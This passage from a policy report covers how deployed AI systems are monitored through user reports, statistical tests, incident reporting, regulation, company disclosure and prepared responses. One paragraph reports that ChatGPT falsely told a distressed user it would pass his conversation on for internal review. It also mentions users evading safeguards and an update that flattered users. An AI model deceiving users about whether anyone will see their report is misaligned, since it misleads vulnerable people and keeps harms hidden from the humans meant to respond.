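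A separate survey of 279 doctors, most of whom used other scribes, found similar problems, including invented examination findings and wrong vaccination records. Some doctors said that scribes reduced typing mistakes and let them concentrate on the patient. The comments are good evidence that dangerous errors occur in real appointments, but not of how often they occur or whether notes contain more errors with a scribe than without one. The study used no reports from patients, who are sometimes the only people who can tell that a note misstates their history.

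### Testing whether one group is over-represented

Reports can also reveal that a system harms one group more than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a sequential test for this. It compares a group's share of the reports, μ, with its share of everyone who uses or is subject to the system, μ₀:

H₀: μ ≤ β × μ₀

H₁: μ > β × μ₀

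The factor β (beta) is the over-representation that the monitor will tolerate. Suppose 10 per cent of a hospital's patients need an interpreter. If β is 1.5, the test should raise an alarm when there is strong evidence that these patients account for more than 15 per cent of the reports about the scribe.

One version of the test is a bet like the one for detecting a fall in accuracy. The hospital starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.85 for each report from a patient with an interpreter and by 0.85 for every other report. The bet is fair if the group's true share of reports is 15 per cent (0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1).

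Suppose 13 of the first 43 reports, or 30 per cent, come from patients with interpreters. The stake is then 1.85¹³ × 0.85³⁰, or about 23. Because this is above 20, the hospital can raise an alarm with the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate as in the accuracy test. To test five groups at once with the same overall false-alarm rate, the hospital would wait until a group's stake reached 100. If 30 per cent of reports come from that group, this takes about 65 reports instead of 42. Dai and colleagues improve on this fixed bet by adjusting its size as reports arrive.

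The alarm shows that a group is over-represented among reports, but the group may not be suffering more harm. Let b be the highest plausible ratio of the group's reports per harm to the average. The group's risk relative to the average is then at least β/b. If β is 1.5 and patients with interpreters report at most 25 per cent more readily than average, their risk is at least 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 times the average. If they might report twice as readily, the lower limit is 0.75 and the alarm is no evidence of extra harm. Under-reporting is probably a more common problem. A group that suffers twice the average harm but reports half as readily will send exactly its expected share of reports, so the test will not detect the extra harm.

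Dai and colleagues first applied the test to reports of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people by age and sex into 29 groups and processed the VAERS reports in their original order. With β at 2 and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. The test might have identified them sooner, though the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

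The second application used data on about 183,000 US mortgage applicants from 2019. Harm here meant a lender refusing someone whose debts were low relative to their income. Nobody had collected reports, so the researchers simulated them under different assumptions about who would complain. The table shows how many reports the betting test needed on average before it flagged any of 115 groups.

| β | Financially healthier applicants report more | Everyone refused reports | Financially healthier applicants report less |
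|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

The first group that the betting test flagged had, on average, 1.65 to 1.98 times the typical risk. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test up to 26 times slower, so Dai and colleagues advise starting with a low value and raising it later, which keeps the test valid. A faster test with only an approximate guarantee was less reliable. When β was 1.6 and financially healthier applicants reported less, the groups it flagged first averaged only 1.05 times the typical risk. Other features of an application can explain a refusal, so even a correct alarm is a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination.

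### Weaknesses of reports, and some remedies

Most failures go unreported. In the scribe study, 415 of the 470 doctors never left a comment, and Dai and colleagues note that some may have corrected the errors without reporting them. The 72 comments about medication amount to 0.14 per cent of all appointments. If the 55 doctors who commented each had an average number of appointments, the rate among their own appointments would be about 1.2 per cent. Even this would be too low if they left some errors unreported.

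The hospital can estimate how many serious errors go unreported by checking a random sample of notes against the recordings. Suppose reviewers find 50 serious errors, of which doctors had reported four. That is a reporting rate of 8 per cent, so 80 reports in a year would suggest about 1,000 serious errors. Because the sample contains so few reported errors, the true number could be from about 400 to 3,600. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate.

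The number of people who could have reported is often unknown. If a charity receives 300 complaints about a chatbot, it cannot tell whether 3,000 people or 3 million had the same kind of conversation. The test for over-representation also requires the size of each group. For the vaccine study, the researchers had to use separate figures for age and sex to estimate how many young men had received a vaccine. Providers and deployers could solve much of this problem by publishing how many people use a system, broken down by group where the groups are large enough to protect privacy.

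People also differ in how willing they are to report. One doctor wrote 151 of the 467 comments about the scribe, and one sleep specialist seems to account for most of a group of 67 comments about sleep medicine. Counting each person once per type of problem would stop a few people from dominating the results. It would not make up for missing reports from people who stay silent because they speak another language, fear annoying their doctor or do not expect an answer. The hospital can offer translated forms and a telephone line, and use its random checks to estimate each group's reporting rate. Those rates would also replace the guessed value of b in the test.

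Reporting takes time, and some of the surveyed doctors already found editing the scribe's notes a burden. A quick rating gets more answers than a written comment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* found that clinicians in the Kenyan clinics gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to 12.5 per cent of 155,450 AI responses. This rate isn't strictly comparable with the scribe's 0.93 per cent because the tools and settings differ too much. A thumbs down doesn't show what was wrong, so a form could start with one click and ask for details only if the user reports a possible danger. The software can attach the draft and the version number automatically.

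Finally, some reports are mistaken or malicious. Dai and colleagues mention "review bombing", in which a crowd floods a site with hostile ratings. Dai, Gradu and colleagues show how false reports weaken the evidence. Let t be how often harmed members of a group report, and f how often unharmed members do, both relative to the average person. If the group is over-represented by at least β, and t is greater than f, then

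share of the group harmed ≥ (β − f) / (t − f)

With β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, at least half of the group has suffered harm. If f is 1.5, the lower limit drops to zero, because false reports alone could explain the alarm. The hospital can limit false reports by accepting only one report per appointment, and can estimate how many are false by checking a random sample of reports against the recordings. If it deletes the recordings after 30 days, it should ask patients to read their notes before then.

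## What should be disclosed to regulators, researchers and the public?

Providers and deployers keep most monitoring results to themselves. Regulators, researchers and the public each need different parts of those results. A regulator investigating a death needs the records of that case, while a parent choosing a chatbot needs to know how often it fails teenagers.

### What outsiders can do with monitoring results

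A provider sees its own system in detail but rarely its competitors', so it can't tell whether a harm is unusually common among its users. Outsiders can compare systems if companies publish figures measured in the same way. Suppose one provider finds signs of suicidal planning in 0.15 per cent of its users each week, and another finds them in 0.3 per cent each month. Over four weeks, the first provider's share could be between 0.15 and 0.6 per cent, depending on how many users show the signs repeatedly, so outsiders can't tell which provider has the larger share.

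Outsiders can also test claims that a provider has little reason to question, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did with ChatGPT's alerts to parents. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that universities, non-profits and other independent organisations study bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers do. But only developers can report reliably on some subjects, such as where their training data came from. The study found through interviews that developers often give such disclosures low priority unless disclosure helps to sell a product or satisfy a rule.

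The third use is to link AI use to official statistics. Suppose a provider changes how its chatbot responds to self-harm in ten regions and leaves ten similar regions unchanged for a month. If the provider tells the health authorities which regions changed, they can compare hospital admissions for self-harm between the two groups. The provider can't do this itself because it doesn't have the hospital records. With about 10,000 admissions in each group, a gap of less than about 3 per cent could easily be chance, so the comparison would reveal only a large effect.

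Anthropic has linked tasks from 100,000 conversations with its model Claude to US data on occupations and wages. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and the company concluded that the average task would have cost $55 in human labour. A statistics office with access to such data could also check whether pay or employment has changed in the occupations that use AI most, which chat data alone can't show. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) cites a precedent for this kind of sharing. Card companies continuously send anonymised payment data to the UK's Office for National Statistics, which makes the data available for research.

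### What EU law requires

The European Commission's *Article 72*, which gives the AI Act's main rule on monitoring as amended in July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. They must use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act, and must include a monitoring plan in its technical documentation. The original law called for a binding template for this plan, but the amendment replaced it with guidance, including a template, which the Commission must adopt by 2 September 2027.

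Providers in areas such as hiring and education will have only three months to use that guidance before the postponed high-risk rules apply to them in December 2027. Makers of medical devices and other regulated products have until August 2028. Article 72 does not require providers to publish what they find. Because its standard is compliance, a provider could satisfy it without measuring whether the system benefits anyone.

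Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms in the table. The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Article 73*.

| Harm | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
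| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| Breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several countries. Within these limits, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the harm. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

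The reporting period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. An organisation that doesn't monitor its system may therefore never have anything to report. The rule is also poorly suited to harms that are visible only in aggregate. For example, a higher miss rate for minority patients may never produce an event that anyone recognises as an incident.

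For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights. It applies if the X-ray tool unlawfully discriminates against minority patients. If the tool misses a pneumonia and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under the EU's medical device rules instead. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes a similar arrangement for other sectors that already have equivalent reporting duties, such as critical infrastructure. This avoids duplicate reporting, but it means no single authority will automatically receive reports of every serious incident involving AI.

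The Commission had to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025, and it published a draft and a reporting form that September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). General-purpose chatbots usually fall outside Article 73, but Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

### What US rules require

The FDA, which regulates medical devices, has asked for advice on monitoring but has not used the request to set new rules. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that manufacturers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how a device will behave as patients and practices change. It asked which indicators hospitals and manufacturers use, what prompts them to investigate, and how they respond when performance declines. Comments closed on 1 December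 2025, and no FDA guidance on real-world monitoring seems to have followed.

Two industry associations and the device maker Olympus replied that the existing rules are enough, according to RAPS's trade news report *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. They argue that every manufacturer must already handle complaints, control faulty products and follow up on feedback, so a separate system for AI would add work without improving safety.

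The argument has some merit, since a manufacturer can look for drift within its existing quality system. But a system that relies on complaints will catch drift only if somebody notices it, and a doctor who sees a few missed cases a year usually can't tell that the rate has risen. The review that Dolin and colleagues cite also suggests that the general rules don't reliably lead to monitoring, since it found that only 9 per cent of registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

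The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to add details about risks specific to AI, such as bias and drift, to the database where manufacturers report device problems. The database's categories currently cover only malfunctions, injuries and deaths. By the association's count, the FDA has cleared more than 1,240 AI devices, most in the past three years.

State laws place separate duties on the largest AI developers and on companion chatbots.

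| Law | Who must report | What they report | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents, to the state's emergency services office | Within 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger to life |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Safety incidents, to the state | Within 72 hours |
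| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Number of referrals to crisis services and protocols for suicidal thoughts, to the state's suicide prevention office | Yearly from July 2027 |

SB 53 mainly covers catastrophes, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or harm from a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The law would usually not cover a chatbot that deepens one user's delusions. From 2027, the emergency services office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports it receives.

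SB 243 comes closer to covering ordinary harm, but its main figure, the number of referrals to crisis services, doesn't account for how many users an operator has. Suppose one operator reports 10,000 referrals and another reports 20,000. If the first has a million users and the second has ten million, the first makes five times as many referrals per user. Even the rate is ambiguous, because the first operator's users may be in more distress or its detector may be better.

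At federal level, companies have made voluntary commitments to the White House, first in July 2023, when seven signed, and again on 29 September 2026, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). On 3 December 2026 the White House announced deadlines for carrying out the accord (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire their auditors before those standards exist.

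### How much companies disclose

Companies disclose little about how people use their models or the effects of that use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Developers earned one point for each item they made public from a list of 100. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. The table shows the total scores of seven of the companies and the percentage of points each earned on three topics that concern deployed systems.

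| Company | Total | Usage data | Impact | Post-deployment monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| Google | 41 | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| Meta | 31 | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 41 | 25% | 29% | 43% |

The score fell from 58 points partly because Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators and made others stricter. But some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the energy used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent to 30 per cent in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

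The index measures openness, not safety. Companies earn points for monitoring if, for example, they reward people who find flaws, disclose misuse incidents or summarise user feedback. None of these points requires a company to state how many users came to harm. A developer can earn a point by disclosing that it lacks a piece of information and naming who holds it. Wan and colleagues note that IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, lack key information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. The index gives OpenAI no point for its estimates of users in distress, although Wan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that OpenAI discloses more about this than Anthropic does.

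The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, examined more than 150 documents about 13 providers. It found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but does not know how often harms and serious incidents occur. Providers report child sexual abuse material, for example, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. The report also warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour confidential disclosure, which may help a regulator but does not let anyone else check the regulator's work.

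### What incident databases can show

Without figures from companies, outsiders often turn to public collections of incidents. These differ in how they find their cases.

| Collection | Where its cases come from | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Reports that people submit, mostly news stories, which editors group by incident | Harms that no journalist covered |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Software that searches the news | The same harms, and stories that the software misclassifies |
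| Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures | Security flaws that researchers and companies report | Harms that involve no security flaw |
| The FDA's device database | Manufacturers' compulsory reports, and voluntary ones from doctors and patients | Problems that nobody linked to the device |

The first two collections depend heavily on the press, so their totals reflect what journalists find interesting as well as what goes wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 documented incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The same rise could occur if AI caused no more harm but newspapers reported that harm 55 per cent more often. Greater use of AI could also raise the total even if the risk to each user fell.

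The totals are also far too small to measure common harms. OpenAI's estimates imply that about 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in ChatGPT. If one in 10,000 of them received a harmful reply, ChatGPT alone would account for about 6,200 cases a year, 17 times the number of incidents documented for all AI in 2025. Incident databases are still useful for discovering types of failure. A hospital buying an AI scribe could search them for errors other hospitals have found, but could not learn how often those errors occur.

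*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Pratt and Tanjaya) found that most providers monitor for abuse but rarely publish summaries of what they find. An incident database that received those summaries would depend less on press reports. Partnership on AI, which published the paper, was the founding partner of the AI Incident Database.

### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic believes no AI company had done this before. The groups wrote questions, and Claude answered each one for every conversation in a sample. The groups received the resulting categories and their sizes, but could not read any conversations.

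| Group | Sample from April and May 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Social and Language Technologies Lab, Stanford | About 250,000 conversations on Claude.ai | How people and Claude divide the work |
| Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | About 250,000 conversations on Claude.ai | How people feel while using Claude |
| METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | About 250,000 conversations in Claude Code, a programming tool | How much time AI saves programmers |

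The samples excluded business customers, and the programming sample included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic train its models on their data. METR's sample covered the periods before and after the release of a new model, to compare the two periods.

Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the work only for users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how they described its method, but the groups reached their own conclusions.

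This is much more freedom than outsiders usually have, but Anthropic still controlled the conditions. It chose groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis, ran it on its own computers and decided which results to release. It withheld or edited categories that described how users had evaded its safeguards. These covered between 3 and 4.3 per cent of conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers why it had changed them. A separate privacy audit did not identify any users.

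### What the three studies found

The Stanford group found that people bring more serious work to Claude than earlier research had suggested. Anthropic's summary says that more than half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a software vendor's account of the pilot, the figure was 56 per cent of conversations that contained a task to carry out, and 12 per cent were high-stakes. If a fifth of all conversations contained no such task, the consequential ones would make up about 45 per cent of the total, which is less than half.

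*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the Stanford group's paper, reports that people led the work in 72 per cent of conversations and tried to fix problems 79 per cent of the time when something went wrong. Captain Compliance reports that people appeared to use only about 13 per cent of high-stakes answers without changing them. These figures suggest that most people supervise Claude, but the conversations don't show what happened afterwards, such as whether someone who carefully discussed a contract with Claude then signed it without asking a lawyer.

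In the Oxford group's early results, Claude's behaviour was correlated with that of its users. For example, warm replies tended to occur with positive users, and refusals with users who pushed back. The results can't show which caused which, since friendly users may also prompt warmer replies.

METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. Its measure is

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / actual time with AI

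Nobody observed how long the tasks would have taken without AI, so Claude had to estimate it. METR compared such estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of programmers and found that the two were correlated. This is encouraging, but the estimates could still be too high. For example, if a task would take two hours without AI and takes one hour with it, the true speedup is a factor of 2. If Claude's estimates were always double the true time without AI, they would correlate perfectly with the true times, but the calculated speedup would be a factor of 4.

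A constant error of this kind would matter less for comparing two models, because it would inflate both factors equally. But the comparison could still mislead if people gave the newer model longer tasks and Claude overestimated long tasks more than short ones. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an earlier test on 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff, found factors ranging from about 1.5 to about 13. An average over thousands of users could hide similar differences.

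METR's study also overlaps with Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to see how people and Claude share the work and how often they succeed. METR can now use similar data to investigate its own questions, but both studies rely on Claude's judgement, so an error in that judgement could affect both.

### When nobody can read the conversations

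The outside groups were less able than Anthropic's staff to guard against badly worded questions. The staff reword their questions repeatedly over several weeks, but the groups could not, because every new set of results needed another privacy review. Anthropic removed all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

Anthropic warns that the accuracy figures it published for the system in 2024 apply only to questions about a conversation's topic. It had not tested questions that ask Claude to judge a user's feelings or its own behaviour. These questions matter most for detecting dependence, distress or flattery.

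Researchers could partly check published figures against conversations that users donate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) recommends that AI companies build tools for users to give their chats to researchers. Suppose 1,000 Claude users did so, and Claude classed 100 of their conversations as frustrated. If human readers agreed about only 60 of them, the classification question would need rewording, or the published figure would need a correction. Volunteers probably hold back their most sensitive chats, so artificial conversations with known answers could test Claude's accuracy on those subjects.

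The pilot was slow and needed a lot of staff time, and Anthropic has not yet decided how far it can expand the programme. Researchers' access would depend less on one company's goodwill if a regulator chose the researchers and required providers to answer their questions.

### A minimum public report

Every large provider could publish a short quarterly report in a common format. The table shows what the report would contain, with invented figures for a chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous advice about medicines.

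| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator and definition | Users who received at least one answer about medicines that could cause serious injury if followed |
| Denominator and period | 2 million users who asked about medicines between July and September |
| Method and error rates | A detector that catches 80% of affected users and wrongly flags 0.4 to 0.6% of others |
| Result | Flagged: 1.0%. Corrected for errors: 0.5 to 0.75% |
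| Results by group | Corrected estimate of 0.5% in English and 1.3% in other languages |
| Benefits | Problem resolved within a week for 71% of people assigned the chatbot and 70% of a comparison group, a difference that could be chance |
| Exclusions | Business customers and conversations that users deleted within a day |
| Incidents and actions | Two serious incidents, and one update withdrawn after six days |

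Each part prevents a different misunderstanding. A provider that published only the flagged share would overstate the problem, because many flags are false alarms. Without the results by group, people who use the chatbot in other languages wouldn't know they face more than twice the risk. Without the exclusions, a hospital might assume the figures cover the version it bought. The provider should also keep its definitions fixed between reports or, when it changes one, publish the figures under both the old and new definitions.

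Much of this disclosure resembles companies' existing financial reporting. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) proposes applying existing international reporting standards to AI, which would bring in people experienced in checking company reports. However, those standards often focus on what matters to investors. An error that harms 200 people may be too small to affect a company's profits, so a public report on harm needs its own list of required indicators.

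A small deployer can't produce all of this. A school might publish only its pupils' results on tests taken without AI, compared with those of a group that didn't have the AI tutor, and rely on the provider for the rest. Researchers would need the chance to investigate their own questions, because the report covers only those that somebody has already chosen. Regulators would also need the records behind individual incidents, which are too sensitive to publish.

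### Four objections to publishing

Companies object that such reports would reveal trade secrets, an objection Pratt and Tanjaya list among the main obstacles to disclosure. But the minimum report contains nothing about how a company built its model, and companies already announce their user numbers when these are high. IBM's score of 95 also shows that a company can disclose far more than most do. IBM is only a partial precedent, though, because its business customers ask for such information and users of consumer chatbots rarely do. If usage by country or subject is commercially sensitive, a provider could round the figures or delay publishing them by a few months.

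Legal exposure is a more serious problem. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities partly because reporting a risk could make lawsuits more likely. A provider that publishes a 0.6 per cent rate of dangerous answers gives an injured user's lawyer evidence that it knew of the problem, while a provider that never measured the rate creates no such evidence. A law could reduce the disadvantage of publishing by requiring every large provider to measure and publish the same indicators. It could also limit the use of the published report in court, much as US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's air accident reports out of damages suits. The protection should cover only the report, so that injured people can still use the underlying facts to prove their case.

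Publication could also help people who want to misuse a system. If a provider reports that its detector catches only 40 per cent of attempts to get help with fraud, criminals learn that they will probably succeed. In its pilot, Anthropic published what people had tried to do but withheld how they got round its safeguards, which removed less than 5 per cent of the material. A provider could likewise tell a regulator the exact weakness at once and publish it after the repair. The delay needs a fixed limit, or a provider could keep any embarrassing figure secret by never finishing the repair.

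The last objection is that publication makes the companies that look hardest for harm seem the most dangerous. Suppose two chatbots each give dangerous advice to 0.6 per cent of their users. One provider's detector identifies 90 per cent of these users and the other's identifies 20 per cent. Ignoring false alarms, the first provider will report 0.54 per cent and the second 0.12 per cent, so the chatbot with the better detector will look more than four times as dangerous.

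Publishing error rates solves this only if the rates are accurate. An independent body could check them by giving every provider the same few thousand conversations, some of which contain the harm, and publishing the share of harmful conversations each detector finds. Readers could then divide each provider's reported rate by that share. Dividing 0.54 per cent by 0.9 and 0.12 per cent by 0.2 gives 0.6 per cent in both cases. The body would have to replace the conversations regularly and keep them secret until each test, because a provider that had seen them could train its detector to recognise them.

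## What should happen when monitoring finds a problem?

Monitoring protects people only if somebody acts on its findings. An organisation should therefore decide before launch which findings will require action, who will make the decision and what that person will do.

### Thresholds, owners and prepared responses

Once a product is in use, the people who built or bought it can usually find a reason to discount a bad result. In March 2025, OpenAI and a laboratory at MIT published troubling findings about heavy users of ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. According to the MIT Media Lab's copy of a New York Times investigation, the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after reports of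 severe effects on some users. The criticism of the study may have been fair, but if the company had agreed on a threshold in advance, staff would have known how strong the evidence had to be.

A threshold should reflect the cost of each possible mistake. Let p be the probability that a fault is real, H the harm of leaving a real fault in place, and C the cost of responding when nothing is wrong. Responding is the better choice if

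p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H)

Suppose one update in ten makes a hospital's tool worse, and the hospital's test detects 80 per cent of the bad updates but also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the others. After an alarm, the probability of a real fault is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64 per cent. If leaving a fault in place would do nine times as much damage as needlessly returning to the old version, the hospital should return to it whenever the probability of a fault is above 10 per cent, so the alarm is reason enough. If needlessly scrapping the tool would do twice as much damage as leaving a fault in place, the probability would have to exceed 67 per cent, so the hospital should investigate first. A response can therefore have a low threshold if it is reversible and does little damage when it proves needless.

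Each indicator also needs a named owner with a deputy and the authority to switch the system off. A default action helps when the owner hesitates. For example, the hospital could automatically return to the old version if nobody decides within 24 hours of an alarm.

Someone should also be responsible for handling reports from users. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, describes reporting 20 harmful ChatGPT answers to OpenAI. The group received one reply, which did not address the harmful content or offer a next step. The sample is small, but if these reports are typical, the true response rate is unlikely to be above 25 per cent.

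A chatbot can also mislead users about whether anyone has received their report. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who came to believe over almost a month that the world's fate was in his hands. When Brooks wanted to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely promised to pass the conversation on for internal review. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools, when applied to the transcripts, repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. OpenAI therefore had tools that could detect the problem, but they would have helped Brooks only if the flags had led to a response.

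### Seven responses

The table gives examples for an AI scribe, the program that drafts notes of medical visits.

| Response | When it fits | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users | They can avoid the harm themselves | Doctors learn that the scribe confuses fifteen with fifty | People stop reading frequent warnings |
| Restrict a use | The fault affects one task or group | Doctors stop using the scribe in visits with an interpreter | That group loses any benefit |
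| Route to a person | Software can recognise the risky cases | A pharmacist checks each dose that the scribe marked as uncertain | It needs enough staff |
| Roll back | The fault arrived with an update | The hospital returns to last month's version | Old faults return as well |
| Retrain | The maker has data that would correct the fault | The maker adds recordings of patients with strong accents | It takes weeks or months and may cause new faults |
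| Withdraw | No smaller step makes the system safe enough | The hospital switches the scribe off | Staff need another way to do the work |
| Compensate | Somebody has already come to harm | The hospital pays for treatment after a wrong dose | It must find the people affected |

Most faults need more than one response. A hospital might warn doctors within the hour, return to the previous version of the model the same evening and wait two months for a retrained one.

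Rolling back a model is possible only if the old version still exists. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, lists missing version control among the risks of AI devices and recommends keeping model versions traceable. A hospital that uses a model over the internet has no copy of it, so its contract should require the vendor to keep the previous version available for some months.

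Fixes need testing too, because a change that helps in a crisis can make ordinary use worse. When OpenAI introduced its notes about earlier warning signs, it compared everyday chats with and without them and found no meaningful difference in user preference.

None of these repairs helps people the fault has already harmed. Suppose the scribe drafts 1,000 notes a day, and for nine working days a faulty version writes a wrong dose in 0.5 per cent of them. About 45 patients then have a dangerous error in their records. The hospital can find them by running the old version on the same recordings and comparing the doses, but only if it still has the audio. An alarm should therefore pause the routine deletion of recordings from the affected period until the search is over.

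### Agreeing on changes in advance

US law lets medical device manufacturers agree some responses with the regulator before launch. The FDA normally assesses a device once, and a manufacturer that later wants to change it generally has to file another submission. That suits a hip implant better than software the manufacturer expects to retrain. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains the alternative, called a predetermined change control plan. In its original submission, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided the device remains safe and effective.

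The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, and the agency published its final, nonbinding guidance for AI devices in August 2025. Plans may include performance requirements for each change and a duty to notify users or update the label.

The maker of an X-ray tool, for instance, might plan to retrain it every month on images from new scanners. The maker would test each version on images not used in training, and release it only if it found at least 90 per cent of pneumonias overall and in each large patient group.

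Frequent updates weaken such a test for the same reason that frequent checks produce false alarms. If an inadequate version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the maker tests twelve inadequate versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. The plan should therefore require a stricter test as the number of updates grows, new test images and continued monitoring after each release.

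A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw. It is least useful when the device contains a general-purpose model from another company, because the device maker cannot know what that company will change. IMDRF lists this as a separate risk. As of June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, but none appeared to be generative AI devices. Much hospital software is also outside the FDA's authority, because US law excludes programs for administrative support and electronic patient records from the definition of a device. A scribe that only drafts notes may therefore need no authorisation. A hospital can still specify in its contract which changes the vendor may make and which tests a new version must pass.

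### When a system is harmless but useless

Operators should usually withdraw a system that causes no detectable harm but brings no benefit. It still costs money, takes up staff time and may collect intimate data. Monitoring can also miss rare harms, and a useless system has no benefit to offset them. In a public hospital, the money could have paid for other patients' care.

Before withdrawing a system, the organisation has to distinguish evidence that the system has no worthwhile benefit from a lack of evidence. It can do this by deciding, before the trial begins, the smallest benefit that would justify the system. Suppose a hospital decides that a scribe must save each doctor at least 15 minutes a day, then compares 100 doctors who use it with 100 who work without it. If daily time spent on notes varies between doctors with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the trial can measure the saving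 to within about 11 minutes.

| Minutes saved per day (95% interval) | What the hospital can conclude | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (−8 to 14) | The saving is too small | Withdraw the scribe |
| 10 (−1 to 21) | The saving may or may not be large enough | Extend the trial to a fixed date |
| 28 (17 to 39) | The saving is large enough | Keep the scribe |

A poor result may also mean that hardly anyone used the tool, as with the AI tutors in Tennessee and Maryland. In that case, one more trial with better training is reasonable. If that trial also fails, low use counts as part of the result, because the hospital has no better way of introducing the tool.

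Some staff will object that they like the scribe. Comfort at work is a real benefit, and the hospital could have included it among its indicators from the start. This argument is stronger for consumer products. Adults may reasonably keep using a harmless chatbot they enjoy, as long as the company does not advertise it as good for their health.

Withdrawing a system also takes preparation. IMDRF warns that clinicians can lose knowledge when they rely on a device for a long time. If a hospital switches off an AI scribe after three years, it may have young doctors who have never written a full note, so it should retire the tool one department at a time. It should also delete the stored recordings.

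### An update that flattered users

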